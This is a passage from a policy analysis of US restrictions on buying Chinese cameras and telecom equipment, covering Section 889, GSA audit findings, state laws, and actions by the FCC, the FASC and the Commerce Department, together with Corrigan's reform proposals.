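States have begun to sue the brands. The law firm Hogan Lovells reported in March 2026 that Texas had sued Lorex and two other equipment makers in February, alleging that they made misleading claims and had ties to foreign adversaries.

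### How covered equipment reached federal agencies

The Army found its recorder on GSA Advantage, the General Services Administration's online store for federal agencies. Sellers there must certify that they don't provide covered equipment. Corrigan and colleagues consider this reliance on self-certification a serious fault in Section 889, because even an honest contractor may not know what is inside its products, and inspecting every contractor would take a "staggering level of resources".

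*Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023), a later audit by GSA's Office of Inspector General, supported them. It examined how the agency kept banned products, including Kaspersky software, which a separate law prohibits, out of its contracts. GSA searched the store for suspect keywords, and between November 2018 and February 2022 it found 32 prohibited items under 23 contracts. All 23 contractors had certified that they offered none.

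Items sometimes stayed on sale or reappeared after they were found. Contractors put ten of the 32 back on the store under slightly different part numbers, which the search missed, although a GSA official later said that only two of the ten still included prohibited software. One contractor took 140 days to remove an item from its price list, although the limit was 30. GSA knew of more than 400 subsidiaries and affiliates of the banned companies but didn't start looking for their products until February 2022, two and a half years after the ban took effect.

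Thirty-two is a tiny number for a program that offers nearly 64 million products and services, and a listing doesn't mean a sale took place, but there were some sales. Fox Business' *U.S. government purchased Chinese technology despite ban* reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration had bought nine Lorex hard drives through GSA. In a January 2022 letter, the Office of Senator Rubio (2022) complained that agencies had bought Dahua products on the store through May 2021. Corrigan told the commission in 2024 of only "a few isolated cases", which is a fair summary of the public evidence. But that evidence is thin. GSA told its auditors that it didn't track which agencies had bought prohibited items.

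In an October assessment of GSA's main management problems, the GSA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the agency "still has difficulty identifying prohibited items". GSA had also lost more than 300 contracting staff while preparing to take over purchasing for other departments.

Corrigan and colleagues also criticize parts of Section 889 that better checks wouldn't fix. Agencies may keep using equipment they bought before the ban, such as a Hikvision camera from 2017. Only Congress can remove a company from the ban, so the company has little reason to make its products safer for federal buyers. They also object that the law treats every use alike, though this is truer of Huawei and ZTE than of the camera and radio makers.

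### The price gap and the companies on no list

Price explains much of the demand. In August 2022, Corrigan and colleagues compared a Hikvision dome camera with similar models on Amazon. Hikvision's cost $90, while South Korean company Hanwha's cost $190, Canadian company March Networks' cost $290 and Panasonic's cost $431. A school that needed 200 cameras would pay $18,000 for Hikvision's and $38,000 for Hanwha's. Wiring and installation would probably cost about the same either way, so the gap in the total bill would be proportionally smaller. The comparison covers only four cameras on one website, so it illustrates the price gap but doesn't measure it across the market.

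A buyer who is barred from buying the $90 camera may choose the next cheapest, which could also be Chinese. Corrigan told Government Technology in late 2022 that companies outside the ban might offer similarly low prices, and that the Chinese government could still pressure them to weaken their products' security. Any ban that names specific companies has this problem, including the federal bans he wants states to follow. If the danger comes from Beijing's power over Chinese companies, replacing a Dahua camera with one from an unlisted Chinese rival does very little to reduce it.

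Banning all Chinese technology would close that gap, but Corrigan and colleagues think it would be "prohibitively expensive, if not impossible". They prefer a provision in Florida's order that directs agencies to avoid technology from companies in seven countries, including China, "as much as feasibly possible". That is more realistic, although an agency with a small budget could decide that a cheap Chinese camera is its only feasible option.

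Federal agencies are also subject to the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which generally limits them to goods made in the United States or in approved countries. China isn't approved, so the act can stop a purchase even when the company isn't on any security list. But it depends on honest paperwork too. In January 2024, GSA's Office of Inspector General reported that the agency's own technology staff had misled a contracting officer to obtain 150 Chinese-made videoconference cameras, which had security vulnerabilities.

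### State laws since 2022

States have taken much more interest in the subject since the CSET report. In April 2025, Fortune reported at least 240 anti-China proposals in state legislatures that year, including some on matters such as land ownership and sister cities. Many of the newer purchasing bills repeat the approach that Corrigan and colleagues criticized in Texas and Georgia. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, found in July 2026 that the year's bills on foreign adversaries mainly banned contracts with entities from those countries, although some singled out goods such as drones.

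Arizona's legislature passed a bill that, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2170* summary, would have stopped companies based in China and controlled by the Chinese state from seeking state technology contracts. The governor vetoed it. If it had become law, a local distributor could still have sold the state a Hikvision camera. In April 2026, the Tennessee House passed a bill on suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, which would also apply to local governments, according to LegiList's *HB 548*.

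ITIF criticized several of the 2025 bills as unfocused. The sponsors said they wanted to reduce the cybersecurity risks of foreign technology, but some bills, including ones in Georgia and Texas, required vendors to verify facts about themselves. States can also make odd choices about which companies to ban. Corrigan pointed out in the 2023 webinar that Maryland had banned products from the e-commerce company Alibaba but not from other firms on the federal lists.

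Other states have targeted the equipment. A 2024 Colorado law requires operators of critical telecommunications infrastructure to exclude equipment from federally banned manufacturers and replace any they already have, but it wouldn't affect a camera in a school corridor.

New York went further, enacting a broader law in December 2025. An earlier bill to copy Section 889's three prohibitions had died in committee before the CSET report came out. According to StateScoop's *New York cybersecurity law seeks to limit tech products agencies can buy*, the new law requires the state's chief information officer to keep a list of restricted technologies. Starting in 2027, neither state agencies nor local governments may buy anything on the list. The summary on BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists "political subdivisions" among the buyers covered, a term that usually includes school districts.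 If it does here, the law will bind the kind of buyer that made most of the purchases in the CSET study. Officials can grant a waiver when no secure alternative is available at a reasonable price, so whether a school could buy a restricted $90 camera instead of a $190 alternative would depend largely on what officials consider reasonable.

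## What Corrigan proposes, and what has been done since

The 2022 report ends with five recommendations and the 2024 testimony with four, which overlap a good deal. Both recommend that the federal government lead, because it has the intelligence agencies and the money, and that buyers get help paying for replacements. Federal officials have since done several of the things Corrigan asked for, but much of the action has come from the FCC, which was not one of the two bodies he wanted to rely on most.

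### The FASC and the Commerce Department

Corrigan told the commission that the FASC should decide what federal agencies may buy, and that the Commerce Department should use the ICTS rule to decide for everyone else. Both can limit a ban to one use of one product and change it later, flexibility that Section 889 lacks. In his example, Commerce could outlaw certain Chinese cameras on the networks of financial institutions and leave them legal elsewhere. He thought these two powers could eventually make the other bans unnecessary if they worked well.

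By February 2024 neither body had issued any orders, although Congress had created the FASC more than five years earlier. Corrigan attributed this partly to legal caution, recalling that Kaspersky's lawsuits had delayed the removal of its software by several years. TikTok had also sued, and its case raised doubts about whether exceptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the ICTS rule, prevented Commerce from acting against the app. Nikakhtar rejected this explanation, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript. She thought the government was stalling because nobody wanted to be responsible for the economic harm. As evidence, she noted that it hadn't even put TikTok's owner, ByteDance, on the Entity List, a step she considered safe from legal challenge.

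Commerce eventually acted, banning Kaspersky's antivirus software before the Biden administration left office in January 2025. *Beyond Bans* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that by that June the government had also announced measures against certain Chinese connected vehicles and was working on restrictions for Chinese drones. Commerce used the ICTS rule for both the Kaspersky and vehicle decisions. It started with a company that had already taken the government to court, which suggests that Corrigan was right about the department's caution, though Nikakhtar could reply that banning a Russian antivirus program also cost little. Neither decision affects the cameras and radios that schools and towns had been buying.

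The FASC has moved more slowly. Its first public order came in September 2025, nearly seven years after Congress created it. The law firm Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, on the council's recommendation, barred the intelligence agencies from buying anything from Acronis AG. The order also requires the removal of Acronis products from those agencies' systems and from others that hold especially sensitive intelligence. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes Acronis as a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland, although Corrigan discussed the power to issue such orders mainly in connection with China.

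The legal news site National Law Review adds that the order gives no reason for the exclusion. Acronis may have received the explanation that the law requires, but other buyers can't learn from it unless they see it too. Corrigan and colleagues complained in 2022 that officials rarely said what was wrong with particular products.

### A list of banned products or a licence for each purchase

Commerce first planned to implement the ICTS rule through voluntary licensing. A business could ask the department to approve a purchase in advance, so it wouldn't have to worry about officials unwinding the deal later. Corrigan and colleagues thought the department would receive more applications than it could handle.

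Commerce had estimated that up to 4.5 million American firms and other organizations import technology that the rule covers. If all 4.5 million filed one application a year, about 87,000 would arrive every week. In 2022 the program had 16 positions, and the department had asked Congress for 114 more. If 130 people split the applications evenly, each would handle about 670 a week, or one every three and a half minutes of a 40-hour week.

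This number is an upper limit, because most importers would probably never apply. In *Using a Sanctions Framework to Fix the ICTS Executive Order*, Kilcrease (2021) expected tens of thousands of applications a year, similar to the number for export licences. At 50,000 a year, each of the 130 employees would have about seven a week. That workload is heavy but not absurd, since Commerce already had 175 to 200 people handling export licences. The number shows only that licensing would collapse if nearly every importer applied, which nobody had much reason to expect.

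Kilcrease has a better argument, that licensing would spend scarce staff time on harmless purchases. The rule covers technology from any company "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of a foreign adversary, but includes no guidance on how to treat minority stakes or joint ventures. A cautious company with any part of its supply chain in China would therefore apply for a license. Commerce would then face pressure to narrow the rule to reduce the number of applications, and could end up exempting dangerous purchases.

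Her alternative, which Corrigan and his co-authors adopted, works like financial sanctions. Commerce would name a company and specify which transactions with it are illegal, such as buying, importing or installing Huawei routers. Other transactions with the company would remain legal. The company could contest the listing, and Commerce could grant temporary exceptions, for instance to let customers keep their equipment until they would normally replace it.

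A list is less flexible than case-by-case review. An official reviewing individual purchases could refuse a router to a power station and approve the same router for a parks department. A list can make some of these distinctions, as Corrigan's example of cameras at financial institutions shows, but someone has to work out each one beforehand, and a purchasing clerk has to understand it. Case-by-case review avoids this but is slow, and the buyer may need the router within a month.

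Nikakhtar objected to company lists for the opposite reason. She told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that naming companies and sectors one at a time was "whack-a-mole", since Chinese firms find ways around narrow laws. She wanted to ban Chinese components and software from whole sectors, phasing the ban in so the economy could adjust. She thought people exaggerated the cost. The United States had put tariffs on more than $350 billion of goods, she said, and even the high estimates of the initial shock were only 0.25 percent of GDP. This comparison probably understates the cost of a ban because, as she acknowledged later in the hearing, buyers can still import goods under a tariff by paying more, but must find a substitute under a ban.

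Commerce's actions so far look more like a list than a licensing system. The Kaspersky ban covers a single supplier and the vehicle measures cover a type of product from a particular country, so neither requires officials to judge millions of separate purchases.

### What the FCC has done since 2022

In October 2022, Corrigan and colleagues urged the FCC to stop authorizing new equipment from companies on its Covered List. They reasoned that if these companies could bring nothing new to market, owners would eventually have to replace their worn-out equipment with something more trustworthy. The next month, the commission voted to stop authorizing new equipment from the five Section 889 firms.

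That order left two large gaps, because models with existing approval stayed on sale and other companies could still use the listed companies' parts.

The FCC has spent the past year closing both gaps and adding products:

- In December 2025 it banned imports of new models of Chinese drones, including those of DJI, the world's largest drone maker, according to Deng (2026), in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy gear*.
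- On June 26, 2026, it said it would extend the 2022 ban beyond new models, as reported in AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Deng writes that this covers older Huawei and ZTE equipment.
- On July 22 it voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).
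- In late October it voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the US market, as Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reported.

The component rule took effect on October 13, and the FCC first used it nine days later to block a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Both contain chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The commission noted that HiSilicon markets the chips as "designed for the surveillance market" and says they can detect human faces. This is odd evidence, because face detection is an ordinary feature of security cameras. The marketing describes what the chips can do, but doesn't show whether they send anything to China.

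Ma (2026), in *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese critics who say the component rule rests more on politics than on evidence and could raise costs for American businesses and consumers. The newspaper is not neutral, but Corrigan makes the same point about cost, and the FCC's case against the two devices, at least as Smalley reports it, does little to rebut the criticism about evidence.

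Corrigan's testimony suggests a more serious objection, which is that the FCC approves or rejects a model for the whole country, while he wanted bans to depend on where a device would be used. If the FCC rejects a dashboard camera, no one may sell it to a missile base or to a delivery driver. The 2022 report treated equipment authorization as a "baseline" on which the FASC and Commerce would build more careful bans. So far, the FCC's restrictions have grown much faster than those bans.

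An import ban also doesn't require anyone to remove equipment they have already installed. A school that installed Hikvision cameras in 2019 can keep using them for as long as they work.

### One list for every government

Section 889 and the FCC's list cover different companies, and as of 2022 neither the FASC nor Commerce had published a list. Corrigan and colleagues proposed a single public "master list" modeled on the Treasury Department's searchable list of sanctions. It would list each banned product, its maker, who is barred from buying it, the law that imposes the ban and, where officials could disclose it, the reason.

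Corrigan and his co-authors proposed that if the Commerce Department didn't issue strong enough orders under the Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) rule, each state should pass a rule against buying whatever federal agencies may not buy. The report's model is a clause in Florida's executive order that covers technology "any federal agency has prohibited" for national security reasons. A small town can't assess a router's firmware, and Corrigan and his co-authors thought more than fifty separate standards would be exorbitantly expensive for governments and contractors.

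The drawback is that everyone would copy the federal government's mistakes. The report concedes that some federal bans may be "mistargeted or out of date", but argues that a shared imperfect list would still be better than a patchwork. That is plausible for a ban like Section 889, which applies to the whole federal government, but less convincing for a ban written for one kind of network.

The Acronis order applies only to intelligence agencies and certain very sensitive systems. But it was issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who heads a federal agency, under a law about supply chain security. Read literally, Florida's clause could require a state parks office to stop using Acronis software, without anyone in Florida knowing what the problem is. A master list could prevent this by recording the scope of each ban, if states copied the scope along with the name.

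For now the information is in several places. The FASC publishes its orders on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, which contractors have had to check since December 2023. The FCC keeps its own list. According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, federal officials have proposed gathering the supply chain rules for contractors into one part of the procurement regulations, Part 40. This would help companies that sell to the government, but not buyers such as school districts, which don't consult those regulations when they look up a camera.

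### Paying for replacements

Congress gave the FCC's rip and replace program about $1.9 billion in 2020, and small telecom companies then asked for $5.6 billion. At the 2024 hearing, Corrigan said the FCC had approved about $5 billion of those requests, leaving the program about $3.1 billion short. He argued that few organizations would remove working equipment at their own expense, so a ban without funding would leave much of it in place.

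Congress didn't fully fund the $4.98 billion effort until December 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *FCC Commissioner Warns Chinese Tech Still ‘Phoning Home’ To Beijing*. The delay mattered because Huawei equipment kept running in the meantime. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington said that Huawei had deliberately courted rural providers near military bases, with prices and loans that no ordinary company could match.

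Corrigan wanted the program to cover more than Huawei and ZTE equipment and to help poorer buyers pay the higher price of alternatives. When Vice Chair Reva Price asked what this would cost, he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that it would take "at least tens of billions of dollars".

That figure must mostly cover private networks, or else far more equipment than CSET found in public ones. If state and local governments had bought ten times the $45.2 million in CSET's records, and replacing it all cost five times the original price, the bill would be about $2.3 billion. These multipliers are guesses, but they suggest that Congress could afford a program for schools and towns even if it wouldn't pay for a general one.

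Whether it should is a separate question. Corrigan and colleagues themselves warned that replacement programs take money from services such as education, and that the new equipment may have its own bugs and backdoors. Where funding wasn't available, they suggested helping governments find out what they had installed, which many didn't know. An inventory is much cheaper than a replacement program, and it would show which equipment is worth replacing early. Kilcrease's idea of letting customers wait until the end of a product's life to replace it seems right for a playground camera but wrong for a cell tower beside a missile field.

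### From an imperative to a cost-benefit test

In 2022, Corrigan and colleagues called removing this technology from state and local networks "a national security imperative". By 2024, Corrigan was saying that the costs of bans "likely outweigh their benefits" for some organizations. He gave the commission the example of a transit authority that would have to shut down half its bus and rail lines to comply.

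The change is real but smaller than these phrases suggest. The 2022 report already said that nobody could replace every untrustworthy device, and that power stations need more security than university quads. The advice to states did change. The report says that states should copy federal bans if the ICTS rule falls short, while the testimony says only that a master list could serve as a baseline for any organization that "wishes" to restrict purchases. The later position fits better with his view that the danger depends on the setting, since a state that copies every federal ban applies the same rules to its parks departments as the Pentagon follows.

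Under Corrigan's proposal, someone must still decide which networks matter. Asked for specifics, he suggested starting with the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security recognizes. Those sectors are broad, and include commercial facilities, food and agriculture, and government facilities such as schools. A useful ban would have to specify particular systems within each sector, such as a water plant's controls rather than the camera in its parking lot.

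Corrigan also wanted Commerce to collect data on how well its bans worked in different sectors and places and for different kinds of product. Section 889 shows the need for such data, because GSA couldn't tell its auditors which agencies had bought banned items. Counting those purchases would measure compliance, but a ban's effect on security is much harder to measure because there is no public count of break-ins through Chinese equipment.

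### Milder measures and broader bans

CNAS argues that Washington relies too much on bans. Officials tend to debate whether to ban a product or do nothing, and because bans are costly, they often do nothing. Its main example is TikTok, which the government had spent five years threatening to ban without doing so. CNAS calls for technical, commercial and governance measures between a ban and inaction, though it acknowledges that existing ones are often inadequate. For a school's cameras, such a measure could simply be a separate network with no internet connection.

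Chad Wolf, a former acting secretary of homeland security, proposes instead that federal agencies and federally funded infrastructure projects stop acquiring connected devices from any company based in China (*We must defeat the Chinese Trojan horse in America’s supply chain*, Washington Examiner, 2026). His examples range from cranes made by state-owned ZPMC, which supplies about 80 percent of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports, to Bluetooth power tools from Milwaukee Tool, whose owner is based in Hong Kong. He argues that data from the tools could reveal when workers come and go at a sensitive site.

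Unlike Corrigan's lists, Wolf's rule would also cover Chinese companies that no one has named. But it treats a drill much like a cargo crane at a port. It also covers fewer buyers than its language suggests, because private customers and school districts spending their own money could still buy anything. The rule would therefore miss most of the purchases CSET recorded.

Corrigan is closer to CNAS on costs. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that bans were only "one policy lever", but nearly all his formal recommendations aim to make bans work better. None of them would do much to create an affordable non-Chinese camera. The one that comes closest would subsidize buyers, and a school would need the subsidy again each time its cameras wore out.
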